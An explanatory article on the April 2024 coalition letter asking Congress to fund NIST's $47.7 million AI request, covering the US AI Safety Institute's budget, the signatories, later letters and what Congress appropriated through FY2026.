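# The April 2024 Letter Urging Congress to Fund the US AI Safety Institute

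## The institute and its budget before the letter

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) was a federal body for testing artificial intelligence models and writing voluntary guidance on their safety. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce, and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. On 23 April 2024, when the institute was less than six months old, a coalition of companies, universities and advocacy groups wrote to the members of Congress who draft NIST's budget. They asked for the full $47.7 million in additional AI money that NIST had requested for fiscal year (FY) 2025 (1 October 2024 to 30 September 2025). The increase was for all of NIST's AI work, including the institute.

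### NIST and the founding of the institute

NIST develops measurement methods and publishes standards, most of which firms adopt by choice. It has no power to regulate companies. *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond*, director Locascio's May 2024 testimony to a House committee, gives everyday examples of the agency's work. NIST cryptography standards protect card numbers in online shopping, its atomic clock supplies the time on stock trades, and its investigators study building failures to improve building codes. On AI, the agency had already published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI systems.

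On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot appropriate money for them. This one gave NIST several tasks, including producing benchmarks for evaluating what AI systems can do, guidelines for red-teaming (attacking a model to find out what harm it could cause) and a plan for working with other countries on AI standards, according to *Highlights for Responsible AI from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal*, a brief by Kraprayoon, Anderson-Samways and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

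In November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced AISI, which NIST would run, at the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union backed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on AI safety.

The White House described the institute's purpose in the *Department of Commerce* chapter of its FY2025 budget. AISI would turn the Risk Management Framework into usable guidelines, tools and benchmarks, and would test models for dangerous capabilities. It would also write technical guidance that regulators could use when considering new rules, on matters such as watermarking AI-generated content and detecting algorithmic discrimination. The department's own press release, *President Biden's Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Would Strengthen Commerce Department's Mission*, left out the regulators and the discrimination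 work and referred instead to reducing the safety and security risks of models. A consortium of outside members would help, and Locascio counted more than 200 companies, researchers and civil society members working with NIST by May 2024.

The administration did not need an act of Congress to start AISI because it placed the institute inside an existing agency that already did AI research. But no law named the institute, listed its duties or obliged a later administration to keep it. The executive order offered little protection either, since President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, according to the note to the US Code on CustomsMobile.

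### How Congress pays for an agency

Congress usually creates a programme in one law and pays for it in another. An authorization establishes a body or programme, sets its duties and may cap its spending, but it provides no money. An appropriation lets an agency spend a stated amount in a given year.

Congress can authorize a programme before funding it. According to the Department of Commerce's *FY 2025 Budget in Brief* (2024), Congress authorized the government's semiconductor programme in the defence act for FY2021, subject to later appropriations. The CHIPS Act of 2022 then provided $50 billion. By contrast, AISI could receive money through NIST's budget although no law authorized it by name.

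NIST gets its annual funding from the Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) appropriations bill. The bill also funds the Census Bureau, the weather and oceans agency NOAA and the Department of Justice, among others (James, 2024, *Overview of FY2024 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*). NIST's laboratories and its AI work draw on one account in the bill, Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS).

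If Congress has not passed an appropriations bill when the fiscal year begins, it can pass a continuing resolution, which funds agencies at roughly the previous year's level. NIST operated under such resolutions for the first five months of FY2024.

The text of an appropriations act often gives little more than a total for each account. Appropriators put the detail in report language, the committee reports and explanatory statements that accompany a bill. For FY2024, this detail is in the *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Mrs. Murray* (2024), printed in the Congressional Record and named for Patty Murray, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee. Section 4 of the act gave the statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as a House-Senate conference committee's statement. Agencies have good reason to follow report language because the committees that write it also write the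 next year's bill. How much it binds them depends on whether appropriators direct an agency to do something, only encourage it to, or set a minimum or maximum.

An earmark is money that Congress directs to a named outside project. NIST passes the money on and oversees the recipient, but none of it pays for NIST's own research. In FY2024, earmarks made the agency's budget look larger even though its laboratories had less to spend.

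### The first $10 million

On 5 January 2024, four senators asked for the institute's first funding. They were the Republicans Todd Young of Indiana and Mike Rounds of South Dakota, and the Democrats Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Maria Cantwell of Washington. Their letter, which Senator Young's office (2024) published, went to Jeanne Shaheen and Jerry Moran, the chair and the senior Republican of the Senate subcommittee that writes the CJS bill. The senators urged them to include $10 million in the bill to establish AISI.

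The senators called the institute a cost-effective way to keep American leadership in AI, and said that it would build on work already under way at NIST. They also set out what they understood NIST would do with the money:

- hire experts in red-teaming and in evaluating what models can do;
- support a joint research centre on methods of evaluating AI systems and on safety;
- support the consortium of outside members.

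In the House, Haley Stevens, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, made the same request in a companion letter, which Stevens's office released.

Congress responded in March with the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2024, a package of six spending bills. Its explanatory statement provides "no less than" the FY2023 level for NIST's existing AI research and the agency's duties under the executive order. It also specifies that "[w]ithin the funds provided, up to $10,000,000 is available" for establishing the institute. Biden signed the $460 billion package on 9 March, Ripon Advance reported.

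That wording limited what the institute gained. "Up to" set a maximum, so NIST could have spent less than $10 million and still complied. "Within the funds provided" meant the money had to come out of the STRS total, which was not increased to cover it.

The politicians who had worked for the money described it more generously. Senator Young's office wrote of "$10 million in initial funding" in *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), omitting the "up to". Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had not signed the January letter but also announced the funding. His press release, *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* (Senate Democrats), kept the "up to" and called the sum a down payment.

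*NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024), a set of slides dated 11 June 2024 from NIST's acting head of program coordination, describes the $10 million as a "reprogramming of NIST base STRS funding". Reprogramming moves money from one activity to another within the same appropriation, so NIST started the institute with money that would otherwise have paid for other laboratory work.

It did so in a year when that base was shrinking. The figures below are from NIST's *FY 2025* budget request summary, in millions of dollars.

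| | FY2023 enacted | FY2024 enacted | FY2025 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's own research and services (STRS) | 890.5 | 857.2 | 975.0 |
| Earmarks (STRS) | 62.5 | 222.8 | 0.0 |
| STRS total | 953.0 | 1,080.0 | 975.0 |
| NIST total | 1,627.3 | 1,460.0 | 1,498.5 |

NIST's STRS account grew by $127 million between FY2023 and FY2024, but earmarks rose by $160.3 million, so the money for NIST's own work fell by $33.3 million. After NIST set aside $10 million for AISI, the rest of its research had about $43 million less than the year before, a cut of nearly 5 per cent before inflation.

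Supporters of the institute also thought the sum was small by international standards. Kraprayoon and colleagues pointed out that the UK AI Safety Institute had started with £100 million (about $126 million), more than ten times the American figure of $10 million, and had already hired several well-known AI researchers. The comparison is rough because it compares the UK institute's initial funding with a one-year maximum for the American one. Even so, $10 million was only a little over 1 per cent of NIST's research budget.

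### The request for FY2025

The administration sent Congress its FY2025 budget on 11 March 2024, two days after Biden signed the FY2024 package. In the accompanying budget justification, NIST asked for an increase of $47.7 million under the heading "Advancing Artificial Intelligence Research, Standards, and Testing to Meet National Needs". The increase would have taken the AI programme under that heading from a base of $35 million and 28 positions to $82.7 million and 72 positions.

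NIST listed four activities that the money would pay for:

- research on the science behind safe development and responsible use of AI;
- testing infrastructure, along with benchmarks and measurements for evaluating AI systems;
- technical guidance, and help in developing standards for measuring and managing AI risks;
- best practices and frameworks for organisations that need to assess the risks and effects of AI.

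The justification divides the same work into two strands. One is AISI, which would create guidelines, benchmarks and metrics, evaluate models for dangerous capabilities, and run competitions and joint research, including on red-teaming and watermarking. The other is wider AI research, standards and testing at NIST, which includes more strategic research on evaluation, the first steps towards a testing infrastructure for advanced models, and help for organisations that use the Risk Management Framework. NIST gave no dollar figure for either strand. The two overlap heavily, since both involve evaluating AI systems for safety, and the documents give no way to work out AISI's share of the $47.7 million.

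The increase NIST requested would have funded 44 new positions: 14 computer scientists, 12 IT specialists, 10 social scientists, 4 program managers and 4 administrative or technical support staff. NIST counted them as 33 full-time equivalents in the first year, the usual allowance for people who start partway through. Their pay and benefits came to about $5.7 million, or 12 per cent of the increase. Well over half of the increase would have gone to outside groups, with $14 million in grants and $13.45 million in research and development contracts. Another $2.8 million was for equipment.

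The one measure of success NIST offered Congress was the number of benchmarks it would evaluate on newly built AI testbeds. It expected to evaluate 3 in 2025, rising each year to 12 in 2029, but none in any year without the funding increase. This is a weak measure for an $82.7 million programme, since it doesn't cover whether anyone would use the benchmarks or whether they would make a model safer.

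The AI money also competed with other items in NIST's own request. The agency asked for $13.9 million more for quantum science and $178.3 million, almost four times the AI increase, to finish renovating its radiation physics building. Locascio told the House committee that roof leaks had destroyed microscopes worth millions of dollars, and cited an estimate that about 63 per cent of NIST's research facilities did not meet federal standards for building condition.

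The Commerce Department had drawn up its FY2025 budget while its agencies were under a continuing resolution, and measured its proposed increases against that level, in effect the FY2023 budget. Congress then cut NIST's research money, which made the request harder to meet. The $975 million that NIST wanted for STRS was $84.5 million more than the FY2023 figure for research, but $117.8 million more than Congress had just enacted. Earmarks made the increase hard to see in the account totals. The administration requested none, so its figure for the whole STRS account was $105 million below the enacted one, even though it would have raised funding for NIST's own research by nearly 14 per cent.

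### $47.7 million, $50 million and $65 million

Officials used several figures for the same budget, which can make press accounts of the institute's funding confusing. The largest, $65 million, is the White House's total for AI across the Commerce Department. Commerce's press release says that AISI "would receive $50 million" of it. The release also lists $8.8 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, and $3 million for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on communications policy. The Budget in Brief adds $1 million for a chief AI officer and support staff at the department's headquarters.

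The $50 million appears to be the same money as NIST's $47.7 million. NIST's submission contains only one increase for AI, which covers the wider research programme as well as the institute. Locascio, who ran NIST, described the $50 million as money for both the goals of the executive order and AISI. Her description fits the submission better than the press release does. Rounding may explain the $2.3 million difference, though Locascio's testimony gives the figure as "$50.0 million", and people do not usually write a rounded figure to one decimal place.

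The department's total does not match the sum of its parts either. The four items come to $60.5 million with NIST at $47.7 million, or $62.8 million with NIST at $50 million. In *Statement of Gina M. Raimondo*, testimony to the Senate subcommittee on 15 May, Raimondo (2024) put the department's additional AI money at $62.1 million, including $8.9 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security. That is close to the sum of the parts but $2.9 million short of the White House's figure. Of all these numbers, only the $47.7 million is supported by a staffing table and a spending breakdown, and it is the one the coalition used in April.

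## What the letter asked for and who signed it

Five organisations led the letter of 23 April 2024:

- Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy;
- BSA (The Software Alliance), a trade association for business software companies;
- the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that works on reducing large-scale risks from AI;
- the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which scientists founded in 1945 in response to the atomic bomb;
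- Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that works on technology policy.

They sent one version to the Senate and one to the House. The Senate version went to Patty Murray and Susan Collins, the chair and vice chair of the Appropriations Committee. It also went to Jeanne Shaheen and Jerry Moran, who led the subcommittee that writes the CJS bill. Both had received the January letter about AISI's first $10 million. The House version went to Tom Cole, Rosa DeLauro, Hal Rogers and Matt Cartwright, who held the equivalent posts.

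### The request and the case for it

In the Senate version of the letter, which the Federation of American Scientists (2024) published, the coalition's main request was for Congress to grant the full $47.7 million that NIST wanted to add to its STRS account "to advance AI research, standards, and testing". The signatories did not ask Congress to reserve any of it for AISI. They mentioned the institute only as background, noting that NIST was setting it up while also putting its AI Risk Management Framework into practice, and that Congress had just provided the institute's first funding. If Congress had granted the request in those terms, NIST would have decided how much of the increase to spend on the institute.

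The letter was imprecise in two places. The coalition described the AI money as funding to "safeguard, regulate, and promote AI", although NIST has no power to regulate. It also wrote that the FY2024 act included $10 million for the institute, but Congress had allowed only up to $10 million.

The coalition based much of its case on NIST's record, calling the agency a "trusted and impartial leader" in technical standards and pointing to more than a century of work across American industries. It argued that this expertise would help NIST find ways to measure what AI systems can do, where they fail and what risks they pose, and that the public would trust AI more as a result.

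The signatories also argued that standards, test methods and objective evaluations "are prerequisites for any effective AI governance framework". For example, regulators could not enforce a law requiring developers to show that a model is safe without an agreed test of safety. Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023) had used the same argument to support a smaller increase for NIST's AI work, $15 million above the FY2023 level. Organisations that disagreed about regulation could all accept this argument, because binding rules would need tests to enforce them and supporters of voluntary standards already looked to NIST to write them.

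The coalition's point about NIST's buildings was accurate but did little to support the request. Citing a March 2024 *Washington Post* article, the coalition wrote that many NIST facilities were in disrepair and that researchers were losing time to makeshift repairs. NIST had estimated its maintenance backlog at $834 million, according to the American Institute of Physics's *FY23 Budget Outcomes* (2023), and Szakal later put it at over $1 billion. But NIST pays for major repairs from a separate account, Construction of Research Facilities. The coalition requested no money for that account, and the $47.7 million for AI research would not have paid for those repairs.

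The signatories wrote that the money was essential to keeping American technological leadership. They did not compare NIST's budget with other countries' spending or explain how the money would affect the United States' position.

### The signatories

The Senate version has 88 signatories, including the five lead organisations.

| Kind of organisation | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 35 | Amazon, Cohere, IBM, Intel, Mastercard, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir |
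| Trade associations | 4 | BSA, Information Technology Industry Council, National Retail Federation |
| Universities and university centres | 10 | Carnegie Mellon, Duke, Johns Hopkins, MIT |
| Nonprofits, think tanks and professional societies | 39 | American Civil Liberties Union, Future of Life Institute, Public Citizen |

A few organisations could go in another row. The LF AI & Data Foundation, for instance, is a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects with corporate backing.

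Many of these groups disagree about AI. Palantir sells data analysis software to military and police agencies, while the American Civil Liberties Union campaigns against government surveillance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, signed alongside OpenAI, which was trying to build advanced AI. The coalition acknowledged a "wide range of AI policy goals". Its breadth is good evidence that few people in the field objected to better-funded measurement at NIST. It is much weaker evidence of agreement about AISI, because the budget line the signatories endorsed also covered NIST's other AI work.

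The list later grew. On the day of the letter, the Federation of American Scientists announced "more than 80" signatories. *Leading Technology Advocacy Organizations Urge Congress to Support NIST Funding Request* (Gastfriend, 2024), a release on ARI's website, gives "more than 90" in the text but lists 101 names. The 13 additions are all companies or investment firms, including Meta, Intuit, Nasdaq, the venture capital firm SV Angel, and SAP America, a subsidiary of SAP, which had already signed. The additions raised the companies' share from 40 per cent to almost half.

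Google and Anthropic are on neither list, and the organisers did not explain why. Their absence does not show that they opposed the request, because companies often leave this kind of lobbying to trade associations, and two that represent large technology companies, BSA and the Information Technology Industry Council, signed. Anthropic had publicly called for more NIST funding in 2023, and in October 2024 it signed a letter, led by the Information Technology Industry Council (2024) and ARI, that asked Congress to write NIST's AI safety work into law. The coalition's documents contain nothing similar about Google, so its position is unclear.

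The leaders of the five main organisations gave different reasons for their support in the press release:

- Brad Carson of ARI wanted the United States to keep leading the "global governance of AI".
- Victoria Espinel of BSA emphasised the practical value to companies, which use NIST's Risk Management Framework to identify and manage risks.
- Dan Hendrycks of CAIS focused on AISI and on reducing the risks of AI while gaining its benefits.
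- Dan Correa of FAS warned that saving money now would be "a shortsighted mistake" for both responsible AI and American competitiveness.
- Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge valued NIST as a forum where many kinds of organisation help to develop policies and guidelines.

Only Hendrycks mentioned the institute. The other four were defending NIST, and most of what they praised existed before AISI did.

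### The "over 10 percent" budget cut

The coalition warned that an "overall budget cut of over 10 percent" in FY2024 had made it harder for NIST to guide the development of AI. It cited a House committee summary, apparently the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2024 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2024*. That summary lists NIST's budget as $1.46 billion, which is $167 million, or 10.3 percent, below the FY2023 level, so the coalition's figure was correct.

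But the total includes earmarks, which do not pay for NIST's own work. The FY2023 earmarks included $45 million for a computing facility for water research at the University of Alabama and $28 million towards a cancer research building at the University of Kansas, according to AIP.

Figures from NIST (2024) make it possible to separate earmarks from the agency's own money, in millions of dollars:

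| | FY2023 | FY2024 | Change | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST total | 1,627.3 | 1,460.0 | −167.3 | −10.3 |
| Earmarks | 394.8 | 303.0 | −91.8 | −23.3 |
| Total without earmarks | 1,232.5 | 1,157.0 | −75.5 | −6.1 |
| of which research and services (STRS) | 890.5 | 857.2 | −33.3 | −3.7 |
| of which facilities repair | 130.0 | 87.8 | −42.2 | −32.5 |
| of which manufacturing programmes | 212.0 | 212.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

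Earmarks accounted for more than half of the cut. Without them, NIST's budget fell by about 6 per cent, mostly through cuts to building repairs. The research account, which paid for AI work and which the coalition wanted Congress to increase, fell by 3.7 per cent. The coalition's figure was almost three times that.

Press reports gave other percentages. Ambrose (2024), in *Many Science Agencies Cut in Final FY24 Budget*, put the cut excluding earmarks at 8 per cent, while FedScoop's *NSF, NIST appropriations cuts met with disappointment as Biden seeks increases* reported a fall of nearly 12 per cent in the total. Both probably counted $27 million in one-time money that Congress gave NIST's manufacturing programmes in FY2023. NIST leaves this money out of its own table, and adding it to the FY2023 figures produces cuts of 8.1 and 11.7 per cent.

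The coalition could have known about the problem with earmarks. In March 2024, Axios' *Congress stuffs NIST's budget with hundreds of millions in earmarks* (2024) reported that the new budget contained $303 million in earmarks. The Computing Research Association's *FY24 Budget Update* (2024) cautioned that earmarks made it very difficult to compare NIST's budgets from year to year.

Even a smaller cut was a problem for NIST. A Democratic staff member on the House Science Committee told FedScoop that Congress had never before cut the programme money in the STRS account. A Senate Republican aide replied that the account had grown a great deal in FY2023 and was still larger than in FY2022. NIST's figures support the aide, showing that the account, excluding earmarks, was 5.5 per cent above its FY2022 level before adjusting for inflation. The coalition's claim would have been easier to defend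 if it had written that NIST's research money had shrunk in the same year that the president gave the agency new work on AI.

### The letters of 2025 and 2026

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) kept asking for the funding. Its *Policy Recommendations*, written for the Trump administration and the Congress that convened in January 2025, again urged funding the full $47.7 million. On 15 May 2025, ARI organised a second coalition letter. The version published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) is addressed to the Senate, and the one published by Public Knowledge (2025) to the House. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) addressed a third letter to the leaders of the House committee and subcommittee on 21 April 2026.

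| | April 2024 | May 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | $47.7 million more for NIST's AI work | The same $47.7 million | More than the current level, with no sum |
| Signatories | 88 (later 101) | 24 | 26 |
| Companies | 35 (later 48) | 4 | 4 |
| Trade associations | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Universities and university centres | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Nonprofits, think tanks and professional societies | 39 | 18 | 17 |

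Much of the 2025 text came from the 2024 letter, but the request had lost its official backing. In 2024 the signatories were supporting a sum in the president's budget. A year later NIST had not submitted a budget for FY2026, and the outline that President Trump released on 2 May 2025 had a single line for the agency and did not mention its AI work. The coalition acknowledged this in a footnote and reused the figure from March 2024. It was therefore asking Congress to fund a request the previous administration had made for a fiscal year that was already more than half over.

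The coalition also changed its wording to emphasize security more. In 2024 it had said the money would support "responsible development and deployment" of AI, while in 2025 it said the money would help prevent misuse by people who threaten public safety and national security. The signatories dropped the word "regulate" and now correctly wrote that NIST could use "up to" $10 million a year for the institute. They repeated the claim of a cut of over 10 per cent and added that Congress had extended the cut through FY2025.

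By 2026, AISI had become CAISI, and the coalition tied its request to the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy. It named no sum but asked Congress to exceed the previous year's $1.85 billion for NIST. By the coalition's account, that included $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for CAISI. Earmarks distorted the total again, this time making NIST look better funded than it was. They made up $663.2 million of the $1.85 billion, according to slides that Szakal and NIST's budget director presented in March 2026, and the agency's own research money had fallen by $13.3 million. ARI had overlooked this in January too, when MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* compared the $1.85 billion with $1.16 billion the year before, when there were no earmarks.

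Almost none of the large companies signed the later letters. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Meta and Palantir signed neither. Anthropic signed in 2025 but not in 2026, and the business software company Workday returned in 2026. Only two companies, the small AI firms Leela AI and Trustible, signed all three letters. Of the groups that led the original letter, BSA signed neither later letter and FAS signed only the 2025 one. CAIS did not sign in 2025, but its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, signed in 2026.

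The organisers did not explain in either letter why the coalition was smaller. Public Knowledge's *NIST Funding Letter on AI Safety*, a notice about the 2025 letter, does not explain it either, and MacKenzie referred only to "two dozen" signatories. The coalition seems to have shrunk after October 2024, when Amazon and Cisco were still willing to sign a joint letter with ARI about NIST's AI safety work.

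Technology companies still supported NIST, though much of that support now came through their trade associations. On 10 March 2025, eight organisations, including ARI and the trade associations TechNet and the Software & Information Industry Association, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to defend the agency's AI work. Their letter, i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025), came a week after NIST dismissed more than 70 probationary employees, according to an Axios report cited in FedScoop's *NIST cuts would put US behind AI eightball, tech groups warn* (2025). The groups warned against downsizing NIST and praised its "light-touch, non-regulatory approach", but did not name AISI or ask for a particular sum. TechNet later led another letter, also signed by the Information Technology Industry Council, asking Congress to fully fund NIST and several other research programmes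 in FY2026.

These letters suggest that the trade associations preferred to defend NIST as a whole under the new administration rather than campaign for its AI safety work. That could explain why they and their members did not sign ARI's May 2025 letter, but none of them said so in these letters. Without BSA as a partner, ARI may also have asked fewer companies to sign.

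## What Congress appropriated

Congress did not grant the $47.7 million. In July 2024 the House and Senate Appropriations Committees each approved a CJS bill for FY2025, but only the Senate committee endorsed the AI request in full. Neither bill became law. In March 2025 Congress passed a continuing resolution for the rest of the fiscal year, which held NIST's research money at its FY2024 level.

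### The House committee bill

The House committee approved its bill on 9 July 2024, eleven weeks after the coalition's letter. The accompanying report, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2025* (House Appropriations Committee, 2024), recommended $1,415 million for NIST, $45 million less than in FY2024 and $83.5 million less than the administration had requested. Other agencies fared worse, and the Commerce Department as a whole would have lost 9 per cent. *House Appropriators Complete FY25 Science Bills* (McKenzie and Ambrose, 2024) noted that tight spending caps left room for increases at only a few science agencies.

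The committee recommended $757.3 million for NIST's own research, which was $99.9 million less than in FY2024 and $217.7 million less than the request. The bill's highlights listed the total for NIST's research account (STRS), $1,003 million, as $28 million more than the request. That total included $245.7 million for earmarks, under the label "Scientific and Technical Research Projects".

The committee was comparing a total that was about a quarter earmarks with an administration request that had none. The Computing Research Association's *FY25 Appropriations Update* on the House bill made the same correction and put the cut to NIST's research at 11.7 per cent.

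On AI, the committee supported "research and measurement science efforts within NIST's core mission objectives". It defined those objectives by citing sections of the defence act for FY2021 and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, both passed before AISI existed. The committee did not name AISI in its recommendations for NIST. It also did not specify an amount for AI, although it did for forensic science ($22 million), drone training for first responders ($8 million) and wildfire research (up to $7.56 million).

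The committee gave no reason for leaving AISI out, and the omission is only weak evidence that it was hostile to the institute. The committee named three NIST efforts it did not support, on climate change, greenhouse gas measurement and diversity, and AISI was not among them. It also encouraged NIST to continue work on AI and biotechnology that prioritised "evaluation, auditing, and red-teaming capabilities", which was close to AISI's work.

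Another passage allowed NIST "up to the request" for research in critical and emerging technologies. The committee did not say which technologies it meant, but the phrase could cover AI. If it did, NIST could have expanded its AI work by the full $47.7 million, but the money would have had to come from a shrinking account. Raising the AI programme from its $35 million base to the requested $82.7 million would have left about $675 million for all of NIST's other research, a cut of roughly 18 per cent.

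### The Senate committee bill

The Senate Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 26 votes to 3 on 25 July 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The bill provided $1,534.8 million for NIST. According to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2025 Appropriations Bill* (2024), the bill "fully funds the President's budget request" for AISI, so that NIST could carry out its duties under Biden's executive order.

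The committee's report was less generous than the summary. According to the Computing Research Association's update on the Senate bill, the report allowed NIST to spend up to the amount the administration had requested for AI, but did not require it to. That limit covered all of NIST's AI work, including AISI, for which the administration had never given a separate figure. NIST could therefore spend the full AI increase the coalition wanted, but AISI was not guaranteed any particular share.

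Unlike the House committee, the senators named the institute and praised its creation. They also commended NIST for seeking public comment on its AI work and directed the agency to keep doing so.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2024), also provided enough money to make the increase realistic. It gave STRS $1,064.2 million, including $99.1 million for earmarks. That would have left NIST $965.2 million for its own research, 12.6 per cent more than in FY2024 and only $9.8 million less than the request.

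The table compares the two bills with the request and the final result, in millions of dollars. The totals come from the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2025 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025).

| | NIST total | STRS total | Earmarks in STRS | NIST's own research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 enacted | 1,460.0 | 1,080.0 | 222.8 | 857.2 |
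| FY2025 request | 1,498.5 | 975.0 | 0.0 | 975.0 |
| House committee | 1,415.0 | 1,003.0 | 245.7 | 757.3 |
| Senate committee | 1,534.8 | 1,064.2 | 99.1 | 965.2 |
| FY2025 enacted | 1,156.9 | 857.2 | 0.0 | 857.2 |

The two committees' STRS totals differ by $61 million, but their amounts for NIST's own research differ by $208 million.

### The continuing resolution of March 2025

Neither bill reached a vote in the full House or Senate. GovInfo, the government's database of official publications, lists no action on the House bill after 11 July 2024, when the committee sent it to the full House. The Senate bill went onto the calendar two weeks later and advanced no further.

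The two chambers would have had to settle a $4.3 billion difference between the bills' totals. The Senate committee made room for more spending partly by designating $4.5 billion as emergency funding, which does not count against the spending caps. Congress also had little reason to hurry in an election year. The Computing Research Association wrote that summer that nobody in Washington expected a final FY2025 budget before the November election, and that a clear win for one party would probably delay it into 2025. Republicans won the presidency and both chambers, and the two bills lapsed when the old Congress ended in January.

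On 15 March 2025, President Trump signed the Full-Year Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, the act gave NIST $1,156.9 million, $303.1 million (21 per cent) less than in FY2024. Congress made the whole reduction by removing earmarks worth $223 million from STRS and $80 million from the construction account. It left the agency's own research money at $857.2 million.

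The act gave NIST's laboratories about $100 million more than House appropriators had proposed and $108 million less than Senate appropriators had. It contained no increase for AI, so any growth in that work still had to come out of funding for NIST's other research.

AISI kept its earlier allowance. The coalition wrote in its May 2025 letter, which Public Knowledge published, that the act had extended the FY2024 funding structure to 30 September 2025, including NIST's permission to spend up to $10 million on the institute. A continuing resolution normally carries over the previous year's conditions along with the amounts.

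Trump signed the act almost halfway through the fiscal year, and NIST could not spend the money immediately. Szakal's slides from June 2025 show that the Commerce Department and the White House budget office first had to review the agency's spending plan, which then went to Congress for approval.

NIST planned to put $10 million of its base research funding into AI in FY2025 and another $8 million into quantum science. The AI money was for research, testing methods, technical guidance and best practices, much like the $47.7 million request. It probably added to existing AI work, because the programme already had a $35 million base. The $10 million matches the maximum for AISI, but Szakal did not mention the institute, so it is unclear how much of the money was for AISI.

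By May 2025, NIST had also lost about 420 employees through voluntary departure schemes and cuts to probationary staff, according to Szakal. The FY2025 request would have funded 44 new AI positions.

### The Technology Modernization Fund award

AISI received one other sum, from outside NIST's annual appropriation. In July 2024 the General Services Administration announced $10 million for the Commerce Department to support the institute's growth. The money came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects across the government (GSA, *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance*, 2024).

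The $10 million award equaled the most NIST could spend on AISI under its FY2024 appropriation. Each dollar of the award was also more useful to NIST, because the agency did not have to take the money from its other laboratories. If NIST spent the full $10 million allowed in each of FY2024 and FY2025, the award brought the institute's identifiable funding to $30 million by September 2025.

Representative Haley Stevens, who had sought the institute's first funding in the House, welcomed what she called a one-time grant but said that AI safety needed "consistent and sufficient appropriations". She also said in FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response* that Congress had not granted her earlier request for an additional $10 million for AISI. That seems to contradict the $10 million in the FY2024 package, which the same article mentions.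 The likely explanation is that she had requested new money, while Congress had only let NIST spend up to $10 million of its existing budget on the institute.

### FY2026

The Trump administration's first full budget would have cut NIST much more deeply than the House committee had proposed in 2024. It requested $832 million for FY2026, $325 million (28 per cent) less than the year before. MeriTalk reported that the administration justified the cut by accusing the agency of funding school curricula that promoted a "radical climate agenda". In July 2025 the House subcommittee that writes the CJS bill instead proposed $1.28 billion, nearly $123 million more than the year before.

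Congress appropriated $1.847 billion for NIST in the law it passed in January 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill*, a summary that credits Democrats with defeating Republican proposals, presents this as a rejection of the administration's plan to cut NIST's research and standards work by $150 million. Congress did reject that cut, but NIST's own research funding still fell slightly.

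Most of the apparent growth came from the return of earmarks. Excluding them, NIST's budget rose 2 per cent, from $1,157 million to about $1,184 million. The basic construction budget grew by $40 million, while the agency's own research money fell to about $844 million. The Senate summary's $1.25 billion for research must therefore include roughly $400 million in earmarks.

For the first time in these bills, appropriators put a figure on NIST's AI work as a whole. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice, and Science Bill* quotes the explanatory statement as providing "no less than" $55 million for AI, with "up to" $10 million for CAISI, the renamed AISI. Americans for Responsible Innovation described the $55 million as a maximum. The difference matters because only a minimum protects AI work when the rest of the research budget is shrinking. Federal Budget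 IQ's version is more reliable because it quotes the appropriators' own wording, which also resembles the "no less than" they used for NIST's existing AI research in FY2024.

The sources do agree on the institute's share. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) also gives "up to $10 million". That maximum had not changed since FY2024, so inflation had reduced its value.

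The $55 million for FY2026 is a total for NIST's AI research and measurement, while the coalition's $47.7 million was an increase on top of a $35 million base, so the two are not directly comparable. The closest comparison is the $82.7 million the programme would have had if Congress had granted the FY2025 request. By that measure, Congress provided about two-thirds of the funding the Biden administration had wanted a year earlier.

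The size of the increase for NIST's AI work is unclear. The new total is $20 million more than the old base, but that difference measures the increase only if both figures cover the same activities, which NIST and the appropriators described differently. Congress also set no FY2025 total for NIST's AI work to use as a starting point. NIST had to fit the increase, whatever its size, into a smaller research budget.

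### FY2027

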